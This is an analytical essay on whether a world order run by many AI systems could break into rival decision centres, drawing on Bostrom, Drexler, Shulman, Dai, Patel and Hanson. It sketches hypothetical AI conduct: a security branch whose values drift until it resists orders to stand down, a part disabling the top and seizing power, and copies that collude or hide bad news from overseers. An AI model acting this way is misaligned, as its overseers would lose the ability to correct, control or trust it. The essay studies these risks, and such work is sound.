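# Divergence among the AI systems that would run a world order

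## What a singleton is and why it would delegate

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the term from set theory, where it means a set with one member, to discuss humanity's long-term future in *What is a Singleton?* (2005, published in a journal in 2006). Advanced AI is one of the things that might bring about such an order, and AI systems might then do most of the work of running it. If they did, a great many systems would be acting for one authority, and any of them could depart from what that authority intends. It is hard to know whether such departures could ever break the order apart.

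### Bostrom's definition

In Bostrom's account, the agency at the highest level can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government on Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation lay within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

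Many different orders count as singletons. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody else could thwart its plans. Two of his cases have no ruler. In one, all advanced cultures come to hold the same values. In the other, a moral code requires its followers to favour one another, until everyone else would benefit from joining too. He counts the shared values, together with the people who hold them, as an "agency" in a broad sense. So "the top" here means whatever agency, process or set of systems should have the final say in the order, such as one machine, a parliament or a procedure.

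All these orders can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. The drawback, according to Bostrom, is that if a singleton goes bad, so does its whole civilisation. A badly run state today copies its neighbours, loses people to them, or is conquered by them. A singleton has no neighbours, so any correction has to come from within.

A singleton could also contain an enormous variety of agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. The top-level authority might enforce only a few background conditions that the inhabitants hardly notice, and the singleton might even create internal diversity on purpose. Pablo, who created the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, describes the requirement as humanity behaving "roughly like a coherent agent". That is compatible with internal diversity as long as the coherence concerns what the order does as a whole. A world order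 can therefore still be a singleton when an AI system inside it has different goals from the top-level authority's. It stops being one when the authority can no longer prevent that system from threatening the authority's supremacy.

Read strictly, the definition excludes any order that cannot prevent internal threats. Whether a large order meets it depends on more than the top, because the top relies on others to put down threats. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies developed far enough to suppress internal challengers. In an AI-run order, AI systems would operate those technologies, so the top would keep its power to prevent threats only as long as those systems did what it intended.

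### Why one order would still divide its work

Suppose an order governs the Earth and some settlements elsewhere in the solar system, and has three branches. The energy branch runs power stations and grids. The security branch watches for threats and can use force against them. The research branch develops new technology, including the next generation of AI systems. Many AI systems run each branch. A "part" is any AI system, or group of them, that acts on behalf of the top, so a single grid controller and the whole security branch are both parts.

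A superintelligence at the top might not want such an arrangement. Humans divide labour because one person can learn and do very little, and a machine might not have that problem. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that there are reasons to divide labour that don't depend on human limits. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so a system gains little by learning them together and can save time by learning them in parallel. Drexler also sees little benefit in merging the day-to-day tasks of unrelated fields, even without human limits on bandwidth, and a designer who forced them into one opaque system would only reproduce the division inside it, where nobody could see it.

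Drexler's most striking evidence is a translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. A managing component sent each sentence fragment to a few small networks from a pool of thousands. The networks started with the same architecture but specialised in different aspects of the text during training. This is decent evidence that specialisation helps even within a task that seems indivisible. It is weaker evidence for using separate agents, because developers trained the networks together on one objective and none of them acted in the world alone.

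Attention is another limit, because a language model can take into account only a bounded amount of text at once, called its "context window". *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), lists this bottleneck among the reasons why capable AI may take the form of many cooperating agents. It also notes that the best available model costs too much for most tasks and that useful knowledge is dispersed. In the example, a controller at one power station knows that a particular transformer is running hot. If it sent all its readings upward, something at the top would have to read them, along with the readings of every other station.

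Supervision has a similar limit. Organisation theorists use "span of control" for the number of workers one manager can effectively manage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies the idea to AI systems that direct other AI systems. It notes that the right number depends on the task, and that sensitive work needs closer and more expensive oversight. A world order might assign one supervisor to a thousand weather-forecasting systems but require far more supervision for any system that can fire a weapon.

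It is unclear how much of this would survive better technology. *Distributional AGI Safety* itself includes the counterpoint that digital agents can communicate at very high bandwidth, so one coordinator could in principle deal with every participant directly, without layers of middle management. That is a reason to expect a flatter order than any human bureaucracy, but the coordinator would still delegate the work rather than do it itself.

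No progress in computing can remove signal delay. Light takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, so a reactor controller on Mars that asked Earth how to handle a fault would wait about 6 to 44 minutes for an answer. It therefore needs the authority to act on its own. At the nearest star, the wait would exceed eight years, and the part of the singleton there would have to settle questions of policy as well as emergencies.

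### Copies of one system, or many different systems

The order could fill its branches in two ways, and a good deal turns on which it chooses.

In one design, the research branch trains a single system and runs copies of it everywhere. The copy at the power station and the copy in the security branch start out identical and differ only in their instructions, tools and what they have seen since. Tomašev and colleagues mention in passing that using copies of one base model reduces misalignment within the group. The argument that copies would be loyal parts builds on this claim.

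The other design is a collection of different systems, each of which does one kind of task. Drexler developed this design under the name "comprehensive AI services". He starts with a behaviour people want, such as translating a text, and asks what could provide it. A translation service may need deep knowledge of the world, but its task ends once it has translated the text. It has no plan for the future and no means of improving itself. Other services handle improvement by developing and testing new ones. Broad abilities come from combining narrow ones, and some services only coordinate others. The energy branch would then have one service to forecast demand, another to schedule power stations, a third to inspect turbines and a fourth to combine their results. In Drexler's view, a sufficiently wide and extensible collection of such services already amounts to general artificial intelligence.

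Drexler also denies that such a collection must behave as one agent. There is no canonical way to combine several agents' preferences into a single scale of value. Services can compete or criticise each other's proposals, and a client can consult one without consulting its rival, which would make no sense if they were one entity. If a collection of services is not an agent, the services alone do not supply the decision-making agency that the definition of a singleton requires, and something else (people, an institution, a further AI system) has to be at the top. Services with bounded tasks would have few aims to pursue against anybody, but Drexler does not treat that as a guarantee. He expects perverse interactions among services to be routine, and calls the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour a real concern.

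Actual orders would probably fall somewhere between the designs. Developers can give the same base model different software and tools, and Tomašev and colleagues observe that this already produces specialisation. The extremes are still worth distinguishing because they fail differently. A flaw in the copied system would be present in all three branches, while a flaw in a turbine inspector would more likely stay in the energy branch. But with specialised systems, the top has to examine thousands of them instead of examining one very thoroughly.

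### Principals, agents and what goes missing between them

Most of the vocabulary for delegation comes from economists. A principal is whoever delegates a task, and an agent is whoever carries it out. The same system can be both, as when the energy branch is the agent of the top and the principal of its grid controllers. Jensen and Meckling (1976) sorted the costs of delegation into three kinds. The principal spends resources on monitoring, the agent spends resources on assuring the principal that it will behave well ("bonding"), and some loss remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this analysis to AI.

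That remainder is close to what later writers call agency loss, the gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent's work produces. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses the term for an AI supervisor that hands subtasks to other AI systems. It adopts two standard mechanisms. With hidden information, the agent knows something about itself before the delegation that the principal does not, as when the research branch offers the security branch a new system and nobody in the security branch can tell what goals it has. With hidden action, the principal cannot observe what the agent does after the delegation.

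They illustrate hidden action with a gold mine whose owner can see whether the miner finds gold, but not whether the miner works hard. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds. Without a find, the mine yields $500. Under a flat wage the miner shirks, so the owner pays nothing and expects $1,000. Because the miner wants money and the owner has some to offer, a $100 bonus for finding gold is enough to make the miner work hard in their example, and it raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433.

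Rauba and colleagues hold that unequal information does no harm by itself, as long as the agents report truthfully and their incentives match the principal's. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes losses that occur without any conflict of interest, which incentive pay does not help with. The second position looks right. Suppose the top orders the cheapest reliable electricity and forgets to mention the river that cools the power station. A controller with no aims of its own carries out the order and heats the river enough to kill the fish, so the top suffers agency loss even though the controller was not disloyal.

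*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) points out that an AI agent can change after it receives a task. Value drift is a change in a system's goals over time, through learning, experience or modification. For example, the security branch might keep learning from every incident, under training that penalises a missed attack far more than a false alarm. Over the years it might class more groups as threats, until it gives more weight to staying ready to respond than to an order to stand down. Unlike agency loss, which concerns results, value drift concerns goals, so the branch could drift a long way before it harmed the top, and it might seem merely diligent until it was ordered to stand down.

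### From a divergent part to a rival

Divergence, in what follows, is any departure of a part from what the top intends, whatever the cause. The controller at the river and the drifted security branch have both diverged, and only one of them sounds dangerous to the order. To get from divergence to a broken singleton, several things have to happen:

1. A part diverges from what the top intends.
2. The divergence escapes correction, because the top does not notice it or cannot put it right.
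3. Divergent parts coordinate with each other.
4. They gain power that does not depend on the top, such as their own energy, computers or weapons.
5. A rival decision centre exists: a part that can keep acting on its own decisions against the top, which cannot restore compliance.

If each of the first four steps had a one in ten chance of happening, given the steps before it, and the fifth was then certain to follow, the whole chain would have a one in 10,000 chance. These figures are only an illustration, and the first is surely too low for a large order. If each part has a probability *p* of diverging, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of *n* parts diverges is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 10,000 parts and *p* at one in a thousand, this is above 99.99 per cent. On those assumptions, some divergence is practically certain, so the safety of the order depends on the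 later steps.

The assumption of independence suits a collection of different systems better than it suits copies. If 10,000 copies share every flaw, the chance that any of them diverges may stay at one in a thousand, but if one diverges, they all do. Some parts could also defy the top more easily than others. A grid controller would need allies and a source of power outside the top's control before it could defy anyone for long, while the security branch has weapons from the first day and might not need allies.

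## When a divergent part counts as a rival decision centre

A warlord with his own army defies the world order, but a grid controller that overheats a river does not. Most divergence in a large order would fall somewhere between these cases, so a test is useful. Bostrom does not offer one, so this report proposes its own. It builds on the two powers in his definition, to prevent threats and to control the domain, though he might draw the line elsewhere.

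A part is a rival decision centre when:

1. It decides against the top on a matter that the top claims the right to decide.
2. It can keep acting on that decision after the top has found out.
3. The top cannot restore compliance by its own means.

The top's own means are the parts that would still obey it and whatever those parts control. Replacing the disobedient part counts as restoring compliance, but bargaining with it does not if the top would have no other option when the part refused. Ordinary incentive pay differs from such a bargain because an employer can dismiss a worker who turns down the bonus.

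The test also needs a time scale. A settlement at the nearest star could defy the top for more than four years before the top heard of it, and that alone should not make the settlement a rival. So "keep acting" has to mean acting for longer than the top needs to learn of the defiance, send whatever it can to stop it, and see whether that works.

### Five hard cases

The following cases come from ordinary states and firms. Both have neighbours, and firms have courts above them, while a singleton would have neither. The cases still show when a divergent part counts as a rival decision centre under the test.

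Suppose a government wants low interest rates before an election and the independent central bank raises them. The bank is acting within its authority, because the legislature gave it the right to set rates. The top does not claim that decision, though the legislature could change the law. If a constitution protects the bank, parliament alone cannot overrule it, and the top is then the procedure for amending the constitution. The bank would become a rival only if a valid amendment ended its independence, the bank ignored it, and nobody could make the bank stop. *Collective Wisdom*, an essay on how groups form judgements, counts a central bank's monetary policy committee among the groups that may qualify as agents, unlike a crowd of pedestrians, so a part can be an agent with its own views without being a rival.

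A province that writes its own school curriculum is in the same position as the bank. A province that keeps the federal taxes it collects and declares its territory independent is different, because the top of a singleton must control both taxation and territory. Whether that province is a rival depends on the courts, money and troops that the federation can use against it. Eleven southern states left the United States in 1860 and 1861 and held out for four years. The Union had the means to restore compliance, as its victory in 1865 proved, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1862. So the test may have a definite answer that nobody knows at the time.

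The army is the case most likely to fool an observer. Its generals let the cabinet run schools and hospitals, but they would remove any cabinet that cut the military budget. Every cabinet knows this and leaves the budget alone, so no soldier has left the barracks for years. The army is still a rival decision centre, because it has settled a matter over which the cabinet claims formal authority, and the cabinet has no other force to use against it. If the generals could dictate on every matter, though, it would be more accurate to call the army the top and the cabinet one of its parts.

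The warlord is the easiest of the five cases to classify. He counts as a rival decision centre because he collects taxes, hands out land and commands troops that the capital cannot defeat. He still counts as one if he flies the national flag and accepts the title of governor.

A part can ruin an order without becoming a rival decision centre in it, so an order that passes the test for rivals may still be in great danger. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore for the London merchant bank Barings, hid trades that broke the bank's limits. They lost more than £800 million and destroyed Barings in 1995. Leeson was never a rival to its board in the sense of the test, because he could defy the bank only while his trades stayed hidden. Once the managers found out, they could close his positions and dismiss him.

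### Formal and real authority

The central bank has a right to decide, which Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call "formal authority". The army has only effective control over decisions, which they call "real authority". Their model explains how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority, even when nobody rebels.

In the model, an agent looks for projects on behalf of a principal. The agent learns what every project would yield with probability *e*, and the principal learns it with probability *E*. A principal who knows the yields picks her own favourite. If she does not know them, she approves whatever an informed agent proposes, because a blind choice could be much worse. If neither of them knows, nothing happens. The principal's favourite project earns her a profit of *B*. The agent's favourite earns her *αB* on average,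 where *α* lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the agent's choice suits her. Before the cost of informing herself, her expected profit is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

Suppose the top is informed on 5 per cent of the energy branch's decisions, the branch is informed on 90 per cent, and *α* is 0.8. The top then makes the choice in 5 per cent of cases, the branch gets its way in 85.5 per cent, and nothing happens in the remaining 9.5 per cent. The top's expected profit is about 0.73*B*. If it refused every proposal it could not judge for itself, it would expect only 0.05*B*. The figures are invented, but they show why a sensible top would approve nearly everything the branch proposed, and the branch would in effect run the energy system.

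Aghion and Tirole find that subordinates gain real authority when the principal has too much to supervise, when decisions are urgent, and when several superiors must agree before they can intervene. An order that governed a planet would always have too much to supervise and urgent decisions to make. Aghion and Tirole also give a reason to hand over formal authority by contract, charter or law, which is that an agent has more incentive to gather information when nobody can overrule how it uses it. The top of such an order might therefore deliberately create something like an independent central bank.

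None of this makes the energy branch a rival if, as Aghion and Tirole assume, a principal with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision. That assumption is reasonable for a firm, where outside courts enforce the owner's rights, but a singleton has no court above it. If the energy branch has run the grid for fifty years and no other system knows how to, the top may still have the right to reverse the branch's decisions but no way to do so. If the branch then refused an order, the top would discover that it has a rival.

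### Subsystems and sub-entities

The top might avoid that situation if it could change the energy branch's goals. Whether it can depends on whether the branch is a subsystem or a sub-entity, a distinction drawn in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An owner can set the goals of its subsystems, as an office manager sets the temperature on a thermostat. A sub-entity sets its own goals, and the larger entity cannot change them at will. The paper's example is a truck driver. The delivery company can give him a route and offer him a bonus, but it cannot rewrite his desires. It also doesn't need to rewrite most of them, because a wish to learn the guitar in his spare time, for example, doesn't affect the deliveries.

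AI parts fit this distinction awkwardly. Chin and colleagues would treat an AI system as an entity if its behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed, and a security branch that has drifted towards permanent readiness would probably qualify. But developers can retrain an AI system to change its goals, which no company can do to a driver. So the branch may have its own goals, as the driver does, and still be adjustable, as a thermostat is. The top can adjust it only if it still has access to the branch's systems and the retraining works.

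If the top cannot change a branch's goal, the branch is a sub-entity in the full sense but not yet a rival. A driver who refuses his route has a goal that the company cannot change, but the company can still dismiss him and take back the truck. The test for a rival is whether the part complies, and a part can comply for reasons the top would not have chosen.

Chin and colleagues also argue that no entity has absolute control. They compare control to herding, in which a shepherd with a dog can move the flock without directing each sheep. A top could likewise have thousands of parts whose goals it cannot set and still decide the order's overall direction.

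### Loyal systems that contradict each other

Parts can come into conflict even when all of them are loyal. Suppose three systems in the energy branch are monitoring a transformer that is running hot. The top has told them to shut down the power station if, and only if, the transformer will fail (*p*) and the failure would spread to the rest of the grid (*q*). They decide *p*, *q*, and "*p* and *q*" by separate majority votes.

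| | *p*: it will fail | *q*: a failure would spread | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | yes | yes | yes |
| System B | yes | no | no |
| System C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each system is honest and consistent, and each wants exactly what the top wants. Yet they conclude by majority vote that the transformer will fail, that the failure would spread, and that these are not both true. If the repair systems act on the first two votes and the control room acts on the last, the repair systems will prepare for a shutdown while the control room keeps the station running. An outside observer could easily conclude that two factions were fighting over the station.

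List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most that the defendant's conduct breached it, while most also find him not liable. List and Pettit prove that the problem is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee that the group's judgements are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them if it accepts every possible combination of rational individual views, gives all voters equal weight, and treats all questions alike, so that two questions with the same votes get the same answer.

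An order can avoid this problem only by giving something up. It could let System A decide alone, or it could hold votes only on *p* and *q* and derive the rest. Here, the second option leads to a shutdown that two of the three systems think is wrong. It also gives System B a reason to vote dishonestly, because if System B voted against *p* as well, *p* would lose its majority and System B would get the result it believes in.

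The order could also require larger majorities. List and Pettit report that contradictions cannot arise if every verdict needs more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes, where *k* is the number of questions. With three questions, a verdict needs more than two thirds of the votes, which for three systems means all three. No question in the table has a unanimous answer, so the systems would decide nothing. List and Pettit warn that a group would be in "suspended animation" if it could act only when its members largely agreed.

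The dilemma also disappears if an odd number of voters can be arranged in a row so that, on every question, all who say yes are on one side and all who say no are on the other. The three systems cannot be arranged this way. System C is alone on *p*, System B on *q*, and System A on "*p* and *q*", so each would have to be placed at an end of the row, which has only two ends.

Developers already build groups of AI systems that vote. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes majority voting as a standard way to combine their answers. However, it deals with single problems that have one right answer, while the dilemma requires several connected questions. *DiscernBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in institutional settings, shows a simpler failure. It compares letting another language model decide between the recommendations of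 three specialist AI systems with taking a strict majority vote. The vote generally led to fewer needless escalations, but it gave no answer when the specialists recommended three different actions, which can happen even if none of them is disloyal.

Divergence among an order's parts can keep it from being one agent, even if every part is loyal. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent: it has states that encode beliefs about how things are, states that encode goals, and the capacity to act on both. A group that affirms *p*, affirms *q* and denies "*p* and *q*" has no coherent belief about *p* and *q* to act on. To be one agent, an order therefore also needs a procedure that combines its parts' views into a consistent set.

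List holds that deep disagreements and even power struggles among members do not stop a group from being an agent, as long as observers have to treat it as one to explain its overall behaviour. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* goes further and argues, from an empirical test, that the dilemma concerns the design of institutions rather than the existence of group minds. For a singleton, the design is more useful to know about anyway. If the order's verdicts contradict each other, the first thing to check should be how it counts votes, because a better procedure may fix the problem without removing any of the systems.

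### Five outcomes

Divergence or bad procedure can leave an order in several different conditions, and only one of them involves lasting rivals.

The mildest is agency loss. The top still has the final say, so it can order the controller at the river to stop.

In paralysis, the top cannot reach decisions or cannot get anyone to carry them out. Chin and colleagues give the example of a government that cannot get enough votes to pass any bill. The deadlock may affect only one matter and leave the rest of government working, unless that matter is critical, like a confidence vote that decides whether the government survives. They also point out that disruption can make humans lose control without any AI system gaining it. Likewise, the top of an AI-run order could lose its ability to govern even if no part had taken over.

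Uniform drift can be much harder to notice. Suppose every system in the order, including those at the top, learns from the same records and gradually comes to value security above everything else. No part disagrees with another, and all of them carry out the top's orders faithfully. Chin and colleagues describe a similar shift in a research community that starts out trying to publish good work and ends up trying to publish as much as possible. If instead only the top kept its old aims, the order would not stay united under it for long, because nobody would be left to enforce its decisions.

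The likely result would then be capture, in which a part takes over the top. For example, the security branch might disable the systems at the top and issue orders in their place. There would be two decision centres during the struggle, which can end within a night. Afterwards a single agency would again make the decisions, with different aims, and the order may be as much of a singleton as before.

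Fragmentation happens if nobody wins. The security branch holds the Earth, the energy branch holds the settlements elsewhere in the solar system, and neither can overrule the other. This is the only one of the five outcomes with lasting rival centres, partly because that is what "fragmentation" means. But the other outcomes can lead to it. In a long paralysis, branches that need decisions may begin to make their own, and a coup that half succeeds may leave both sides standing. Fragmentation is not always the worst outcome for the inhabitants, who might be better off with two decent governments than with one cruel one that nobody can challenge.

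### Does the definition settle the matter?

Someone could object that the question is empty. If a part could overthrow the top decision centre, that centre never had the power over internal threats that Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires, so the order was never a singleton. No singleton could then break up from within.

"Singleton" might describe a condition that can end, like "bachelor", which stops applying to a man when he marries. The objector can answer that the word is more like "immortal", since a man who dies was never immortal. Bostrom's own text favours the first reading, because his remark that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" would be pointless if the definition already guaranteed stability. On this reading, the agency at the top could be able to prevent every threat it faces in 2300 but lose that ability by 2400.

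But even if the objector is right about the word, people thinking of setting up an AI-run order would still want to know whether it would hold together. They couldn't learn that from a definition, just as nobody can learn whether they are immortal from the fact that immortals never die.

Technically Exists' blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018) argues that probably nothing could satisfy the stricter reading. It defines a universal inevitable threat as one that would eliminate every possible agency, whatever that agency did. One candidate is the heat death of the universe, after which no information processing could take place. Another is the decay of a false vacuum, in which a bubble of lower-energy space would expand at the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. If there is even one such threat, no agency can prevent all threats to its existence. This seems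 right if "any threats" includes physical disasters, but it matters little for rivals, because heat death would destroy the top decision centre without putting another in its place. If the definition covers only threats from other agents, an order could conceivably meet it.

A harder problem is what "ability" means. A goalkeeper who can save penalties does not save all of them. If an ability to prevent threats had to succeed every time, Chin and colleagues would say that nobody has it, because any plan can fail, no system can counter every possible disturbance, and delegation itself gives some power away. If a high chance of success is enough, then a true singleton can fall. Suppose an order counts as a singleton even though the top has a one in 1,000 chance of losing its supremacy in any given year. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent, and its chance of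 lasting 10,000 years is below 0.01 per cent. An order meant to last that long would have to keep reducing the risk.

Conversely, parts may be able to overthrow the top but have almost no chance of doing so. Armed guards standing behind a ruler can kill him, though it may be practically certain that they won't. It is not obvious whether such a ruler can "prevent" the threat, but this seems to depend on where the guards' loyalty comes from. If he chose them, can check on them, and can replace any who waver before they act, their loyalty is one of his own means. If they merely happen to like him, he is relying on luck. The top of an AI-run order might have to rely less on luck than human rulers do, because it could train its guards and copy the ones it trusted.

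## The argument that AI copies would be loyal parts

If the top can copy a guard it trusts, it could fill every other post in the order the same way. Several writers think that an organisation of copies would have few of the conflicts of interest that trouble human organisations, and that it could therefore grow much larger. Applied to a world order, their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers can copy an AI system exactly, including its goals.
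2. Agents with the same goals have no reason to deceive or exploit one another.
3. Deception and exploitation among members are a main limit on how large an organisation can grow.
4. So an order of copies could grow to the size of the world without internal rivals.

Such an order could still suffer agency loss, but its parts would accept correction, since they would want what the top wanted.

Bostrom gives a short version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Human organisations become less efficient as they grow, partly because of agency problems, and they have trouble keeping secrets. An AI system might avoid much of this, because its modules need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole system. A competitor would then find no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe. However, a designer would still have to make sure that the modules' preferences matched the system's.

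### Shulman's superorganisms

The most detailed version of this argument is in Shulman (2010), *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*. An emulation is a software model that mimics a human brain closely enough to do a person's work, and anyone with the hardware could copy it like any other file. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if each member is ready to sacrifice itself for the group's aims.

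Employers would gain a lot from this readiness to be deleted, because it would allow two practices that work poorly if copies try to escape. An employer could save an emulation's state at its sharpest, start a fresh copy from that state for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times over on tasks shorter than an hour. An employer could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest.

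Some people might not mind deletion. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. Someone with that view might regard the deletion of a day-old copy as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. Others might believe deletion is death and consent anyway, as a soldier might die for her country if she knew somebody would carry on her work.

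The same techniques could produce trusted officials. The employer would question copies of one saved state, put them in staged situations, and inspect their software. Experience might still change a copy's values, so members of the superorganism would agree to deletion after a limited time. A government could then staff its army, police and bureaucracy with billions of copies, replacing each after a short period of work with a fresh copy of the same state. Shulman imagines as many as one copy for every other resident. He notes that a government could use them to uphold a liberal democratic constitution or to run a permanent totalitarian state.

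This argument is better than the claim that copies share goals, because it allows for goals that change. A copy that would turn against the government after ten years of police work won't reach that point if it runs for only a week. But whatever it learned that week is lost unless somebody adds it to the saved state, and doing so might also carry over the change in goals.

Shulman expects competition to favour superorganisms. If employers can copy workers freely, wages fall until they barely cover hardware costs, and even a modest productivity advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for computers. War might favour superorganisms too. Suppose that whichever of two powers strikes first destroys the other but loses 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Those losses would horrify self-interested individuals, but for a superorganism they would resemble the deletions of an ordinary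 working day, since it could soon run new copies on new hardware.

He also describes a peaceful route to a singleton. Two states that distrust each other, each run by its own superorganism, could enforce a treaty through joint inspection teams with copies from both sides. Open-source software would protect the teams from tampering, and each member would have its own way to raise the alarm. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. The teams would regularly return to their saved states to keep inspectors from carrying military secrets home. More superorganisms could join until the arrangement covered the world. A singleton formed this way would contain groups with different goals from the start, and its unity would depend on mutual inspection at least as much as on loyalty.

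### Companies made of copies

Other versions of the argument concern AI systems that are not copied from a brain. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, sketched one in a mailing list post, *trade or merge?* (Dai 2008), which considered two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each side knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but have larger agency costs inside the new company. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive for two AI systems.

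Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, extended this to whole economies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Large companies have advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more output, but the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, so companies tend to stop growing at a certain size. In Dai's example, a company's workers are all AGIs that try to do what the chief executive wants. This removes almost all the coordination costs that come from differences in values, including the cost of monitoring workers. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AGI should not control everything.

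In the discussion below the post, Dai explained one of these savings with the example of a monopolist who does not know what customers would pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine costs $1 to make, and that one customer would pay up to $10 for it and another up to $4. The seller has to charge both the same price. Charging $10 brings a profit of $9 from one sale, and charging $4 brings $6 from two, so the seller charges $10 and the second customer goes without a machine that he values at $3 more than it costs to make. Asking the customers would not help, because both would name a low figure, but copies with the same values could believe each other's answers.

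Dai thinks some countries may foresee all this and put their entire economies under one AGI, which would let them outcompete countries that refused. He compares this to the time when many people in the West supported central planning because they expected it to outperform markets. He admits that the comparison is also a warning against predicting the future from theory, as he is doing.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes an AI-run company in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), though he is only 25 per cent sure that real ones would be roughly like this. He imagines replacing all 30,000 of Google's middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" keeps sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they have learned. The copies exchange internal representations instead of words, so Patel expects almost no miscommunication.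 He concludes that the company would have no principal–agent problem, because every employee would pursue only the company's profit and have the judgement to see what mattered most.

These copies are assumed to share memories as well as goals, which is a much stronger assumption than shared goals alone. One reader of Patel's essay objected that communication between copies would still use computing power. With a fixed budget, a company that splits a project between two copies finishes it sooner, but each copy gets half as much computation and must use some of it to keep the other informed. The reader guessed that a single copy would often be the better choice.

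Patel expects much larger companies, because he accepts the economist Ronald Coase's theory that companies grow as it becomes cheaper to do business inside them than on the market. But he does not think that one company would inevitably take over the economy, because a company's internal plans need some outside measure of success, which profits and losses now provide, and a company that grew too large might lose touch with what its customers want. If he is right, loyal parts would not make up for a singleton's lack of neighbours, because agreement among a million copies would be poor evidence that a plan was good.

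### Loyal to whom?

Two copies of a miser both want money, but each wants it for himself, so they have reason to cheat each other. A reader made this point in a comment on *Shulman On Superorgs*, an Overcoming Bias post about Shulman's paper. If every emulation believes that the individual comes first, they all share a value but gain little from sharing it. To be loyal, they would have to put the organisation's needs, as its chain of command defines them, above their own desires. The premise about deception is therefore true only of goals that do not refer to the agent who has them. Two controllers that want the grid to stay up can trust each other, but if each wants *its own station* to stay up, they may fight over spare parts, even if they are exact copies.

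Shulman has a partial answer. Suppose emulation A cares only about her own future selves and is about to split into B and C. If A cares about both equally, her wishes are best served when B and C also care equally about each other. So before splitting, even a selfish emulation would have a reason to make her descendants unselfish towards one another. This works only if she cares about both and can change them.

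Copies can also be loyal to each other without being loyal to those in charge. Bostrom observes that building a superorganism requires only part of what would be needed to control AI in general. The builder must be able to give many agents the same goal, but does not have to be able to choose what that goal is. Suppose the research branch tries to build systems that serve a world parliament, but mistakenly builds systems that want the parliament to have high approval ratings. The copies would not cheat each other, but the parliament could not trust any of them to report bad news.

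Patel expects a similar problem at the top of his imaginary company. The AI managers would know everything about the business, while the shareholders would know roughly as little as they do now. Conflicts of interest within the company would disappear, but the conflict between the company and its owners would get worse.

Copies might find a coup easier than humans would. In Bostrom's example, sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty. But thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. Human plotters who foresee this may decide to leave the existing rules alone. Copies with a common goal would have much less to fear from each other, because nothing in that goal would set the winners against each other afterwards. If their goal differed from the goal at the top of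 the order, they would therefore probably capture it.

So the argument gives some reason to expect that an order of copies would not fragment. To show that the copies would obey the top, it also has to assume that their shared goal is the one the top intended. Another of Patel's readers thinks this assumption is realistic, because developers can control an AI system's values far better than any employer can control a person's. That may be true, but the loyal-parts argument gives no support for it.

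### Hanson's objections

Overcoming Bias is the blog of Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about emulations. In his reply to Shulman, Hanson agrees that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but he doubts that the advantage is large or that keeping their values the same is easy.

He points out that systems with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. For example, two loyal repair crews might both drive to the same broken transformer and leave another one burning. This counts against Dai's hope that one system could run a whole economy most efficiently, but it poses little threat to the order's unity, because both crews will still go wherever the top sends them next.

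Hanson's doubts about keeping values the same are more serious for a singleton. He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small file that every part of a large system could store using almost no resources. But values may be hard to separate from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

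Exact copying avoids this difficulty at first, because copying the whole system also copies its values, wherever in the system they are. The difficulty returns when the top wants a copy to learn something new without changing its values. If nobody can tell which changes in the system are new knowledge and which are new values, the top must either prevent its copies from learning or accept that it cannot fully trust them. Using short-lived copies, as Shulman describes, in effect gives up some of the learning.

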